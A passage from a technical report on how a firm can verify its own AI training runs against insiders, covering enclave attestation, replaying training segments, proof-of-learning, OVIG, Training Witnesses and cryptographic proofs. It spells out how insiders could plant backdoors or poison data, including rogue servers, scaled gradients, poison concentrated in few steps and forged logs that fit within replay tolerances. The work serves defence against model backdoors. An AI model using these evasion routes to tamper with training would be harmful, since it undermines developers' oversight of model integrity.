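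This design still relies on the virtual machine and the GPU driver inside it. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) presents an alternative for a Huawei AI chip that requires no trust in the host. The host normally queues the chip's work, so a malicious host could add a task, such as copying memory. The ASCEND-CC firmware checks the list of tasks before the model starts and blocks the host's access to the chip's memory while the model runs. The design suits the insider problem because an AI developer's administrators control the hosts, but Dhar and colleagues evaluated it on inference (running a finished model), where it caused a slowdown of less than 1%.

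Most measurements on Nvidia hardware also concern inference. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, compared runs with confidential computing on and off on a single server in June 2026. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a similar comparison on an older chip. The table compares these results with the two measurements of training.

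| Study | Hardware | Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoczynski and colleagues, 2025 | Intel TDX | Fine-tuning two modest language models | Under 8% |
| Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Intel processor enclave, no GPU | Training a small vision model | About 3,000% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Nvidia B200 with Intel TDX | Inference, well configured | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Nvidia B200 with Intel TDX | Inference, standard software | 30–40% |
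| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, July 2026 | One Nvidia H100 with Intel TDX | Inference | 11.5–20.2% |

The 1–3% overhead can't be assumed to hold for training. Asad and Grunseid separate two sources of overhead. One is a fixed amount for each operation that involves the host, which shrinks in relative terms as batches grow. The other rises with the encrypted traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server. Training uses large batches, so the fixed overhead should matter little, but at every step the GPUs have to exchange their gradients, the directions in which each has calculated that the weights should change. If these exchanges take a quarter of each step and encryption halves their speed, the step takes 25% longer. If they take a twentieth, it takes 5% longer.

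A firm that finds it too expensive to do all its training inside enclaves could use them only for the 20 post-training segments, which make up 2% of the computation. If the whole run costs $100 million, even a 40% slowdown on those segments would add only $800,000.

### Thousands of machines

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) studies how features built into AI chips could let auditors and governments check what developers do. It notes that trustworthy output from an enclave on one chip may reveal too little about a training run across many chips, and it leaves open how a network of enclaves could report on the whole run.

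An insider can poison a model through a single unprotected server. Each server usually computes gradients from its own share of the batch, and the cluster averages them. An administrator could connect an unprotected server that trains on poisoned examples and scales up its gradients so that they still have an effect after averaging. The protected servers would then apply the average to their weights and sign an accurate record of doing so.

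To prevent this, every server has to know that the others are genuine. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs with eight per server has 1,250 servers, and needs 11,250 reports if each GPU and each virtual machine produces one. Checking them all would take about a minute at 5 milliseconds each. One coordinating enclave could check the reports and issue each server a certificate for this run, and servers would refuse connections from any machine without one. This avoids having every server check every other, which would involve some 780,000 pairs.

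Keeping such a system running is harder, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and each replacement has to pass attestation before the run can use it. O'Gara and colleagues, who discuss fixed groups of chips that connect only to one another, list securely admitting replacement hardware as an unsolved problem.

The links between processors also need protection, since administrators manage the switches that gradients pass through. O'Gara and colleagues noted in 2025 that Nvidia's H100 had dedicated hardware to encrypt traffic to the main processor, and that NVLink would probably need the same. Asad and Grunseid later tested B200s with encrypted NVLink traffic, but they used one physical host, and their figures leave out the network between servers, which a frontier run also depends on.

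The signed message also becomes more complicated. Developers often split a large model so that different machines hold different layers, and only some of those machines read the training data. O'Gara and colleagues ask how anyone could reliably verify a dataset in that arrangement. Each server could sign hashes of the batches it read and of its piece of the checkpoint. The coordinating enclave would then check that nothing is missing and hash the list of hashes, much as a firm does for a dataset of many files.

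### Who approves the measurement

An attestation report identifies the code, but people must decide whether that code should run. Spoczynski and colleagues keep the approved measurements, which they call "golden values", in their transparency log. An insider at the developer who can add a value to the approved list doesn't need to break the enclave. The insider can write training code that mixes in an extra file, add the code's measurement to the list, and get a valid signature from the chip.

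Changes to the list therefore need a second approver and a log entry, just as releases do. The approver should also be able to build the program from the reviewed source code and get the same measurement, so that they don't have to trust one that someone else computed.

Code can also pass review and still work poorly. Jin, Duan and colleagues used attestation to show that an AI agent's replies had passed through a safety filter. In their tests, one such filter caught only 54% of unsafe content, and they stress that proving the filter ran does not prove safety. A developer that attests its filter for poisoned training data would likewise prove only that the filter ran, and the filter could still miss poisoned data.

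Training code can change many times a day, and each change produces a new measurement. The firm could avoid constantly re-approving measurements by measuring only a small launcher that rarely changes. The launcher would hash whatever training code it loads and add that hash to the signed message. This would keep the list of approved measurements short, but someone would still have to read each version of the code that a declared run uses. Emergency fixes are the weak point, because reviewers are least careful when a run is failing. An insider could wait for such a moment or cause one.

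### Debugging access and firmware

Engineers usually fix a failing run by logging in to the machines, but an engineer who can open a command line inside the enclave can also edit the weights. SGX and TDX also offer debugging modes that let the host read and change protected memory. The attestation report shows whether debugging is enabled, and a verifier should reject the report if it is.

An AI developer guarding against insiders can let more data out of an enclave than a cloud customer can. A cloud customer uses an enclave largely to keep the cloud company's staff from seeing its data, but an AI developer's own engineers can often see the weights anyway. The enclave can therefore export logs, gradients and copies of checkpoints, and engineers can debug a copy on ordinary machines. The firm has to prevent changes from getting back into the enclave. Some faults appear only at full scale,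 though, and will be difficult to reproduce outside.

The training code runs on top of firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chips. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) observes that the strength of an attestation depends partly on how current the list of reference values is. An administrator might reinstall an old firmware version with a known flaw, leaving a genuine chip running vulnerable code. The verifier can set a minimum version, but someone then has to follow the chip makers' security notices and update that minimum.

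The chip maker's control of the signing keys helps against insiders, because a dishonest employee of an AI developer normally has no hold over Intel or Nvidia. It helps less if the developer designs its own chips, and O'Gara and colleagues mention such projects at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. With Nitro Enclaves, the certificate chain ends at Amazon's cloud business, which also runs the machines. Amazon could use the enclaves to protect a training run from most of its own staff, but an outside auditor would still have to trust Amazon.

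Enclave protections don't cover people with physical access to the hardware. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that enclaves are designed to withstand software attacks, not physical ones. O'Gara and colleagues say that existing enclaves aren't physically secure enough to deal with untrusted operators, so a data-centre technician with the right equipment might be able to forge an attestation report.

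### AFTUNE: training outside the enclave, checking inside it

Jin, Zhang and colleagues avoid most of the problems of large clusters by keeping the training itself outside the enclave. Their system, AFTUNE, fine-tunes a model on ordinary GPUs, records hashes during training, and later recomputes selected parts of the training in a processor enclave. They designed it for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights the customers may not see. One threat they list closely matches the insider problem, with a malicious employee adding a backdoor to the training set and removing it from the set after training.

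AFTUNE divides the work into a grid, with the model's layers along one side and the training steps along the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 layers, on 2,048 examples in batches of 16 takes 128 steps. Blocks of four layers and eight steps give a grid of 8 by 16, or 128 blocks. For each block, the software hashes everything that crosses its edges:

- the activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) and the gradients coming back, at every step
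- the weights and the optimizer's running averages, at the start and end of the eight steps

The customer chooses which blocks to check only after the cloud company has handed over all these hashes. The enclave loads a chosen block, confirms that the stored values match their hashes, repeats the eight steps for those four layers, and compares its results with the recorded ones, allowing for small rounding differences. Neighbouring blocks share edges, so the recorded values link back to the published hash of the starting weights and the customer's own hash of the data, neither of which the cloud company can quietly change. Dividing the training into blocks also keeps each check within the enclave's limited memory, which was 16 gigabytes in these tests.

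With a simple update rule, recording slowed training by 18–36% for Llama-3.1-8B and by 11–28% for the larger Qwen3-14B on Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. Switching to AdamW, which keeps more running averages, raised the slowdown for Llama from 21% to 33% at the same block size. Storage for the 2,048 examples took 131 to 201 gigabytes, so 100,000 examples would need roughly 6 to 10 terabytes.

Checking is much slower than training. Checking one Llama block takes 48 seconds in an enclave, so a single enclave would need 1.7 hours to check all 128 blocks of a job that took 76 seconds on the GPU. Several enclaves can share the work, but most customers would check only a sample.

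How well sampling works depends on what the insider did. Replacing 200 examples in consecutive batches affects 13 steps, which could fit within two blocks. If the customer checks a random 20% of the grid, the chance of catching at least one of those blocks is about 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Jin, Zhang and colleagues calculate 35.9% for almost exactly this case. They calculate a 97.8% chance with half as much checking when the customer concentrates on the first four layers, because poisoned data has to enter there. Only 16 blocks contain those layers, and one enclave could check them all in about 13 minutes.

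An insider who expects this would edit the weights of some middle layers instead. If the edit changes 10% of the weights at a single step, it may affect only one block, in which case the customer has to check half the grid for an even chance of finding it. Secretly adding a training step is worse for the insider because it changes every layer's weights and so disturbs all eight blocks for that stretch of steps.

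*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which concerns training with mathematical privacy guarantees, uses a processor enclave to hold the weights, apply every update and generate the random numbers. An ordinary GPU only calculates gradients, and the enclave recomputes a sample of them. An insider therefore cannot edit the weights directly and can only return false gradients. However, every update has to go through the processor, which would be a serious bottleneck for a very large model.

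Inside a firm, the code in AFTUNE's enclave would probably be easier to approve than a full training system, because it only recomputes layers and compares numbers. Keeping the choice of blocks secret is the harder problem. Jin, Zhang and colleagues warn that checks made during training can reveal which blocks the verifier tends to check. An infrastructure administrator could learn this by watching the job queue, so the verifier should wait until the last hash is in the log before checking, or run the checks on machines that the infrastructure team does not schedule.

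## Repeating parts of the training run

AFTUNE gets its assurance from recomputing parts of the training. Its enclave only protects the computer that does the recomputing, and a verifier inside the firm may not need one. She can replay a segment of the run by loading the recorded checkpoint at its start, running the recorded batches through the recorded code on machines she trusts, and checking whether the result matches the next recorded checkpoint.

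Replay suits an internal verifier, who can usually see both the weights and the data. She reruns a segment from its recorded inputs and compares the result with the recorded output. In the running example, the two differ whether the insider added examples, connected a rogue server or edited the weights halfway through the segment, so she doesn't have to guess which method the insider used. She also doesn't have to trust the training machines or their administrators, because a false record fails to reproduce.

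Testing the finished model is a much weaker check than repeating parts of its training. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared normal fine-tuning runs of 10,000 steps with runs in which an attacker manipulated 100 steps to change the model's answer on a chosen example. With Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the manipulation worked on all ten examples tested, while the share of words the model predicted correctly differed by only 0.024 percentage points, too little to notice in a table of benchmark scores.

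Besides the segment's recorded inputs, the verifier usually needs the ending checkpoint itself, not just its hash, because rounding errors can make her result differ slightly.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a protocol. It was meant for companies that need to show that they, and not a thief, trained a particular model, and for customers who want to check that training they outsourced to strangers was actually done. The trainer saves intermediate weights and records which examples went into each batch. The verifier then picks some pairs of consecutive saved weights and repeats the training steps between them.

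*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), which concerns claims that a model trained on a particular record, gives the condition for a valid log. For every recorded step *i*,

d(θ₍i+1₎, g(θ₍i₎, x₍i₎)) ≤ ε

where θ stands for the weights, *x* for the batch, *g* for the training step, *d* for a measure of distance and ε for the tolerance. The recorded result has to lie within ε of what the verifier gets.

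Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a log takes at least as much computation as training the model. A thief who has only the finished weights must invent a training path that leads to those weights, and they calculated that running gradient descent backwards takes at least as much computation as running it forwards.

Some ways of forging a training record don't require running training backwards. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two. An attacker can choose starting weights that look random but lie close to the finished ones, and then invent only the short path between them. An attacker can also construct a batch of examples whose gradient pushes the weights in any chosen direction. In 2022 the laboratory behind the original proposal published a follow-up titled *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.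 *SciCheck* also cites work in which adversaries made logs that pass the check with less computation than honest training requires.

The compute needed to forge a training record offers little protection against insiders. A thief wants to avoid paying for a training run, but an insider who alters one segment in a thousand needs to forge only 0.1% of the run, on the employer's machines, and may be willing to use ten times the compute that honest training of that segment would take. The security analysis also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the trainer's random choices, such as the seeds and batch order, but a training engineer can look them up.

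### Fixing the order after the data

Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call proof of training data. It has to hold against any attacker with a feasible amount of computing power, including one who uses more than the original run did. The standard requires faithfulness, meaning the verifier can detect checkpoints that don't follow from the declared data. It also requires uniqueness, meaning the trainer cannot find a second dataset for which honest training would produce the same final weights, even given a long time to look.

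Replay tests faithfulness. Uniqueness is harder to establish, because a forged history can also replay perfectly. Suppose an insider trains segment 990 on extra examples. If the insider can then find and record innocent-looking inputs that lead to the tampered checkpoint, or close enough to pass, the verifier will find nothing wrong. Committing to the dataset beforehand stops the insider from inventing examples, but the insider can still choose the initial random weights and the order in which the run draws the committed examples.

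To remove that choice, the firm first deposits the hash of the dataset. Someone outside the training team then supplies a random number, and the software derives the seed from it. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of every batch. Training begins only after the seed is set.

If the seed were fixed before the data, a member of the data team could work out where each example would fall and arrange for harmful ones to land together near the end, when little training remained to undo their effect. If an engineer could pick the seed after seeing the data, they could search for one that gave a convenient order. Deriving the seed from the dataset's hash alone would leave a small gap, because an insider could keep adding harmless documents, each changing the hash and so the seed, until a useful seed came up. The random number from outside closes this gap.

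Choi and colleagues require developers to fix these seeds and save what is needed to reproduce the run, but not to change how they train in any other way. If a firm collects its post-training data only after pre-training is over, each stage needs its own commitment and random number. In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of the text it learns from, so the firm must also record that text and the scores it received. Replaying the update shows that the weights followed from these records, but not that the model wrote the text or that the scoring was honest, so the verifier would have to spot-check those separately.

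### A cheap test for skipped data

Replaying everything would cost as much as the original run. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for tests cheap enough to apply to every segment, and found a useful one in the way models memorise. For an example *d* and weights *W*, they define

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on d)

so that M is high when the model predicts *d* better than text it hasn't trained on. In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia models of 70 million and 1 billion weights, M for a segment's data was highest, on average, at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, and then faded. A trainer who invents checkpoints without training on the declared data will lack this pattern.

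The same effect gives an upper limit on how much declared data the trainer skipped. The verifier measures how much M jumped during the segment, both for a sample of the segment's examples and for held-out ones, and finds the level below which a tenth of the held-out jumps fall. If the trainer used all the declared data, few of the segment's examples should fall below that level. If 3% of them do, the trainer skipped at most about 30% of the data (3% divided by 10%). Choi and colleagues also look for unusual changes in the loss and in the distance between neighbouring checkpoints. They say their methods add as little as 1.3% to the run's computation.

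The memorisation test targets the wrong attack for a firm worried about insiders, because an insider who adds 200 poisoned examples and still trains on all the declared ones leaves the expected pattern intact. Liu and Sharma (2026) make this criticism in *Training Witnesses*, and found in their own tests that the method does not reliably detect added data. Choi and colleagues concede that any low-compute check will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs in only a few points. Yet just 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, in an experiment cited by Banerjee and Aarne. The low-compute tests are worth running because they may point to segments that deserve a replay, but they can't replace replay.

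### Why an honest replay gives different numbers

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001 and rounds it down. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the chip, the low-level software and how the job is divided among machines.

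Each discrepancy is tiny, but it slightly changes the weights the next step starts from, so the discrepancies tend to grow over a segment. Su and colleagues add that chips differ in how they combine operations and in when they switch to less precise formats to save time.

A firm that owns its machines can try to remove the differences between the original run and the replay. It can use the same type of chip, the same software and the same division of work, and choose routines that always add numbers in the same order. Liu and Sharma repeated the start of a training run for a small model with 100 million weights on the same hardware, and the results were bit-for-bit identical. Where this works, the verifier needs no tolerance for small differences and can compare hashes.

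Exact replay doesn't always work. In *SciCheck*, repeated runs of an image model on an Nvidia H100 gave different results because the chip's routines for that kind of model were not reproducible. Exact replay also requires the verifier to divide the work across chips as the original run did. If a 100-day run is split into 1,000 equal segments, each takes 2.4 hours on the full cluster. A verifier with a tenth of the chips would need a day for each segment, and dividing the work differently would probably bring back the rounding differences.

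Another approach is to record how the trainer's machine rounded, so that the verifier's machine can round the same way. Su and colleagues found that the rounding records in one such system took up more than a thousand times as much storage as their own system needed, and that checking added 4.75 times as much computation as it did in theirs. Part of the reason is that the system has to log rounding decisions throughout the model, even when the job trains only a small part of it.

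### What fits inside a tolerance

The remaining option is to accept small differences. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the replayed and recorded end weights, then divide it by the average distance the two moved from the starting checkpoint. If the weights moved 10 units on average and the replay ends 0.1 units from the record, the error is 1%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a threshold.

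The threshold has to be high enough for honest runs to pass, but an insider's forged segment also passes if its error is below the threshold. In *SciCheck*, the verifier sets the threshold by replaying segments of her own run, with a safety margin. For the image model with irreproducible routines, thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one test, a forger computed only the first 35 of a segment's 50 steps and made up the rest. The segment passed because its error was 0.58 and the threshold was 0.65.

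A single distance between the recomputed and reported weights can also miss tampering. An insider can move the weights a short way in a carefully chosen direction, which may change one behaviour a great deal while barely affecting the distance. Long segments make this harder to detect because rounding differences accumulate even in an honest run, and the verifier has to raise the threshold to allow for them.

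Su and colleagues measured this directly. Their attacker adds a second gradient to the normal one, computed to make the model give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing, and scales it up as far as the verifier's check allows. The targets were examples that the model got right by the narrowest margins. With no check, the attack changed 86 of 100 answers for Qwen3-4B. Against the memorisation test it did just as well. Against a proof-of-learning check based on the distance between weights, the result depended heavily on segment length:

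| Model | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classification) | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B (language model) | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 (image classification) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are the shares of attacks that succeeded. A segment in the running example has about 100 steps, so a verifier that relies on weight distance alone may be vulnerable to these attacks.

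### OVIG: comparing gradients

OVIG, the system that Su and colleagues built, held the same attack to 0% at every segment length they tried, up to 2,000 steps. They designed it for customers who pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. The provider saves a checkpoint every *s* steps and commits to all of them before anyone draws the segments to check. For each drawn segment, the procedure is:

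1. The verifier authenticates the two saved checkpoints against the commitment and replays the steps between them.
2. She computes the gradient on the same batch twice, once at her own end weights and once at the recorded ones.
3. She takes the difference between the two gradients for every weight, or for a random sample of weights, and sorts the differences by size.
4. She compares the sorted differences with limits at a series of percentiles, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the gradient. If any limit is exceeded, she rejects the segment.

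Su and colleagues compare gradients rather than weights because the update rule can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. They compare a range of percentiles because a single average could hide a large change that an insider made to a few weights. They set the limits at three times the largest differences they saw when replaying honest training on nine models of Nvidia GPU and one from AMD.

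The system also detected every instance of four cruder forms of cheating: dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision, and tampering with the input data. The resulting differences were typically hundreds to millions of times larger than the limits.

Before the threefold margin was applied, at most 0.43% of honest segments failed. When Su and colleagues kept the margin but reused limits on a different dataset, layer range, input length or GPU, the highest failure rate was 1.1%, after a change of dataset. But if each honest segment has a 0.5% chance of failing, a verifier who replays 50 has a 22% chance of at least one false alarm. She would rerun a failed segment on other hardware before accusing anyone, since a faulty chip can also cause a mismatch.

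These results are encouraging but narrow. In the main language-model experiments, the job trained about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's 4 billion weights, while a frontier developer's post-training may adjust all the weights of a far larger model. The limits are based on observation rather than proof, and Su and colleagues warn that they may not hold after a substantial change to the model, software or hardware. They also did not test attacks on the optimizer's running averages, which an insider could edit without editing the weights.

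The 0% applies only to segments that the verifier opens. Su and colleagues suggest checking 5% or 10% of them. In their modelled run of a million steps, divided into segments of 2,000 steps, a committee of five checking 5% of the segments added 14.3% to the cost of training. Lengthening the segments from 1 step to 2,000 cut the provider's storage from about 90 terabytes to under 50 gigabytes.

If 5% of segments are rechecked, a single altered segment has a 95% chance of going undetected. OVIG compensates by requiring the provider to put down a deposit, about $493 for that job, which it loses if a check fails, so cheating to save on computing costs doesn't pay on average. This deters a cloud company trying to cut its costs, but an employee working for an intelligence service posts no deposit and may consider a 5% risk of dismissal or prosecution worth taking.

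### Training Witnesses: a record of every step

Liu and Sharma avoid most of the storage by checking steps during the run. For every step, their software records a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights and running averages before and after the step. Once that record is fixed, the software randomly chooses whether to replay the step. It replays about 1% of steps, immediately and on the same hardware, and then discards the data it no longer needs.

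The software fingerprints the weights at every step by multiplying each weight matrix by a small set of fixed random vectors and hashing the results, because hashing all the weights directly would be too slow. To change a row of weights without changing its fingerprint, an insider has to alter more entries in the row than there are vectors. Each replayed step also directly compares one randomly chosen weight, so the more weights an insider alters, the more likely they are to be caught.

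The records can also help to show that data was *not* used, which the memorisation test can't do. The software hashes every sequence of a set number of consecutive words in each batch. To check whether the model trained on a particular document, such as the answers to a safety test, a verifier hashes the document the same way and searches the records. If it isn't there, and the replays confirm that the steps used only the recorded batches, the model probably never trained on it. The search finds only exact wording, so an insider could evade it by paraphrasing the document.

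An insider might hide data in the training code. The software therefore extracts the compiled update program, measures its size and hashes it. A program that contained thousands of documents would be suspiciously large.

For a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs, recording and replaying made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any amount of added data that previous research suggests would be enough to poison a model, but they spread the added data evenly over the run. With 1% of steps replayed, the chance of catching at least one of *k* bad steps is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That is 92% if 250 poisoned documents are in 250 different steps, 10% if the insider puts them all in ten steps, and 1% if they all fit in one batch. It is less clear whether such a concentrated dose would leave a lasting backdoor.

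The guaranteed chance of detection is much lower than the experiments suggest. If an insider designs a change to the weights that doesn't affect the fingerprint, the proven chance of detecting it at each step is 1% multiplied by the share of weights that differ. In a model of 100 million weights with 20 random vectors, such a change could involve only 21 weights, making the guaranteed chance about two in a billion. A change that small would teach the model almost nothing, and when Liu and Sharma optimised a model of that size against the fingerprint, the fingerprint still flagged every altered version they reported.

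The weak point against insiders is that the recording software runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scramble the program to make its signing keys hard to extract, and they assume that the trainer can't copy or modify it. They gave an AI agent the software and eight hours to produce a convincing false record. It failed, but they call this a minimal exercise and not a professional audit. They also assume that the attacker has only an ordinary user's control of the machine. That fits an engineer, but an infrastructure administrator has more control and could study the program for months. An enclave would be an obvious place to run the recorder.

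### Where to spend the checks

*SciCheck* gives the basic formula for sampling. If a forger made up a share *s* of the segments and the verifier draws *k* of them at random, the run passes with a probability of at most about (1 − s)ᵏ. With ten draws and 10% of the run made up, that limit is about 35%. In tests on three types of small model, between 31% and 49% of such forgeries passed. With 30% made up, 2–4% passed, and with half made up, none did.

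*SciCheck* also screens runs with a statistical model of the gradients' averages and spread, but when forgers copied the statistics of genuine training and added some noise, the statistical detectors told forged runs from honest ones barely better than chance. Nearly all of the procedure's ability to detect forgeries came from replay, which took less than a second and a half per submission. The whole procedure still took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining, because the verifier first trains her own reference model. An internal verifier could skip the reference model and use only the replays. The largest model in the tests had 500,000 weights, so the timings are weak evidence about frontier training.

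To plant a backdoor, an insider needs to tamper with far less than 10% of the run. *SciCheck* calculates that its check would catch tampering in a single segment only 1.5–12% of the time. The table applies the same reasoning to the run of 1,000 segments, with the verifier picking segments at random and never picking the same one twice.

| Segments replayed | Share of the run's computation | Chance of a catch if 1 is altered | If 5 are altered | If 20 are altered |
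|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 50 | 5% | 5% | 23% | 65% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 500 | 50% | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

If a verifier replays 50 random segments of a 1,000-segment run, it has about a two in three chance of catching an insider who altered 20 segments, but only a 5% chance of catching one who altered a single segment. To have a 95% chance of catching the second insider, it would have to replay 950 segments. Random checks still have some value as a deterrent, since with 50 checks per run, an insider who alters one segment in each of ten runs has a 40% chance of being caught at least once.

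The firm can do much better by deciding in advance which segments matter most. Replaying all 20 post-training segments takes 2% of the computation and covers every alteration made there. For a $100 million run, that costs about $2 million, compared with $5 million for 50 random segments. With $5 million, the firm could replay the 20 post-training segments and 30 random ones from pre-training. The chance of catching a single altered pre-training segment would drop from 5% to about 3%, a small loss in return for complete coverage of post-training.

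An insider who knows about this policy would probably tamper with the last few pre-training segments instead, since they have the least training after them. The verifier can extend full coverage backwards by replaying another 0.1% of the run for each segment, and draw the remaining checks more heavily from late pre-training. She should also replay any segment with an unusual event in its history, such as a restart, an emergency fix or a sudden jump in the loss. Replaying ten of these would take 1% of the run's compute.

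As with AFTUNE, the random choices of which segments to check have to stay secret until the insider can no longer react to them. *SciCheck* describes a problem with revealing them one epoch at a time. An insider who knows there will be ten checks can safely fake the rest of the run after seeing the tenth. To prevent this, the verifier can wait until the firm has committed to every checkpoint, or decide on each segment separately with a fixed probability, so that the insider can't predict later choices from earlier ones.

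Replaying all of post-training also has limits. Replaying segments 981 to 1,000 shows that the finished model follows from checkpoint 980, but an insider could already have tampered with that checkpoint. The replay uses the declared data and code, so it will reproduce any poison they contain. If the tolerance is loose, an insider can make the largest change allowed in each of the 20 segments and add the changes together. The verifier also has to run the replay on machines and software that the insider cannot alter, because otherwise the insider can make the replay agree.

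## Cryptographic proofs of the training computation

A verifier who replays segments of a training run needs machines that insiders cannot alter, and she may miss tampering in any segment she doesn't replay. A cryptographic proof of training would solve both problems. The firm's computers would train the model and also produce a proof, a file much smaller than the model, which the verifier would check with a short program on her own computer. If the declared inputs and steps did not produce the committed checkpoint, nobody could make a proof that passes, except with negligible probability.

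A verifier checks a proof the same way whoever made it, so controlling the machines gives an insider no advantage. A technician who extracts a key from a chip can forge an enclave's report, and an infrastructure chief may be able to falsify every log in the firm, but a sound proof does not rely on a signature that either of them could forge. It also covers every training step, so an insider who alters one segment in a thousand can't count on the verifier sampling a different one. The board, the safety team and an outside auditor can all check the same proof without a GPU.

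### The statement that the firm proves

Before training, the firm deposits hashes of the starting weights *w*₀, the dataset *D*, the code and settings, and the seed. Afterwards it deposits the hash of the finished checkpoint. The proof then establishes that files matching these hashes exist, and that:

- for every step *t*, the batch b₍t₎ is the one that the seed selects from *D*
- for every step *t*, (w₍t+1₎, o₍t+1₎) = U(w₍t₎, o₍t₎, b₍t₎, s), the training step defined at the start
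- the weights after the last step match the hash of the finished checkpoint.

The statement needs to say only that such files exist, because in practice the only files that match the hashes are the ones the firm committed to. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statement of this kind for fine-tuning and suggests recording the hashes with a notary before training starts.

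The proof rules out skipped, added and reordered steps. It does not cover anything done to the data before the commitment, so a model trained faithfully on poisoned data still gets a valid proof.

Someone also has to confirm that the proof covers the declared training procedure. Engineers must translate the training code into a form that proof software can handle, and an insider who does the translation could leave out a check. The translation therefore needs the same independent review as an enclave's list of approved measurements.

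### Turning a training step into arithmetic

Most proof systems work with additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime, which means that the numbers wrap round to zero when they reach the prime. A computation written entirely in this form is an arithmetic circuit. For a model with a single weight *w*, an input *x*, a target *y*, a squared-error loss and a learning rate η, one training step becomes four equations:

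a = w·x,  e = a − y,  g = 2·e·x,  w′ = w − η·g

The prover, meaning whoever produces the proof, has to show that every equation holds. A training step for a large language model involves billions of equations.

Weights are fractions, so the software multiplies them by a fixed scale and rounds. With a scale of 100, 0.53 becomes 53 and 1.20 becomes 120. Their product is 6,360, which has to come back down to the original scale as 64. A circuit has no operation for rounding, so the prover supplies the answer *q* = 64 and a remainder *r* = 10, and the circuit checks that

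6,360 + 50 = 100·q + r,  with 0 ≤ r < 100

Adding 50 makes the result round to the nearest whole number. Without the limit on *r*, an insider could enter any *q* and choose an *r* that balances the equation. A missing limit is easy to overlook in a long circuit.

Exponentials and similar functions would need very many equations, so the prover instead shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses tables with 65,536 entries. The exponentials in a language model's attention layers need more precision than one table allows, so zkLoRA splits each input into five pieces, looks up each piece and multiplies the results.

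Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in training. Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, and a method called sumcheck lets a verifier check a sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the terms are f(0,0) = 1, f(0,1) = 2, f(1,0) = 3 and f(1,1) = 4, and the firm claims that they total 10. The formula f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂ gives all four terms.

1. The prover adds up the terms over x₂ and sends the line 3 + 4x₁. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and checks that 3 + 7 = 10.
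2. She picks a random number, say 5, at which the line gives 23. The prover sends f(5, x₂) = 11 + x₂, and she checks that 11 + 12 = 23.
3. She picks another random number, say 7, at which the new line gives 18. She checks that f(5, 7) is indeed 18.

An insider who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false first line, such as 3 + 5x₁. Two different lines cross at most once, so they almost certainly differ at a randomly chosen number. If that number is 5, the false line gives 28 instead of 23, and the insider has to defend 28 in the next round. Real systems choose from a much larger range, about 2²⁵⁴ numbers in the system that Liao and colleagues built, so escaping detection by luck is practically impossible. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

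The last check requires a value of *f*, and a polynomial commitment lets the verifier confirm that value without handling all the data behind it. Like a hash, the commitment fixes the data in advance, but it also lets the prover prove the value at a point such as (5, 7). The software can also derive each random number by hashing everything the prover has sent so far, so the verifier doesn't have to be present and the firm can keep the proof to be checked later.

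### What fixed-point rounding proves

Developers normally train in floating-point arithmetic, where an honest replay can give slightly different numbers. Fixed-point arithmetic with a stated rounding rule has exactly one correct result, which makes it easier to verify. But if a developer trained in floating point and then proved a fixed-point version of the run, the proof would cover a different checkpoint from the one it deploys. The developer has to either train in the proof's arithmetic and accept some loss of quality, or allow small numerical differences in the proof.

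Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, point out that existing systems verify a rounded computation and give no direct guarantee about the exact result. They construct proofs in which the prover and verifier both calculate approximately. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose output is within a distance Δ₀ of the exact result, and almost always rejects a claim that is further away than a larger distance Δ. There is no guarantee for claims between these two distances.

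Tolerances are harder to handle here than in replay, because a cheating prover can use the tolerance in every round to shrink its error a little. Das and colleagues counter this by working out the tolerances backwards from the last check, so that a large error in the output stays too large to pass. They prove their results mathematically, but nobody has yet shown that the method is fast enough for training.

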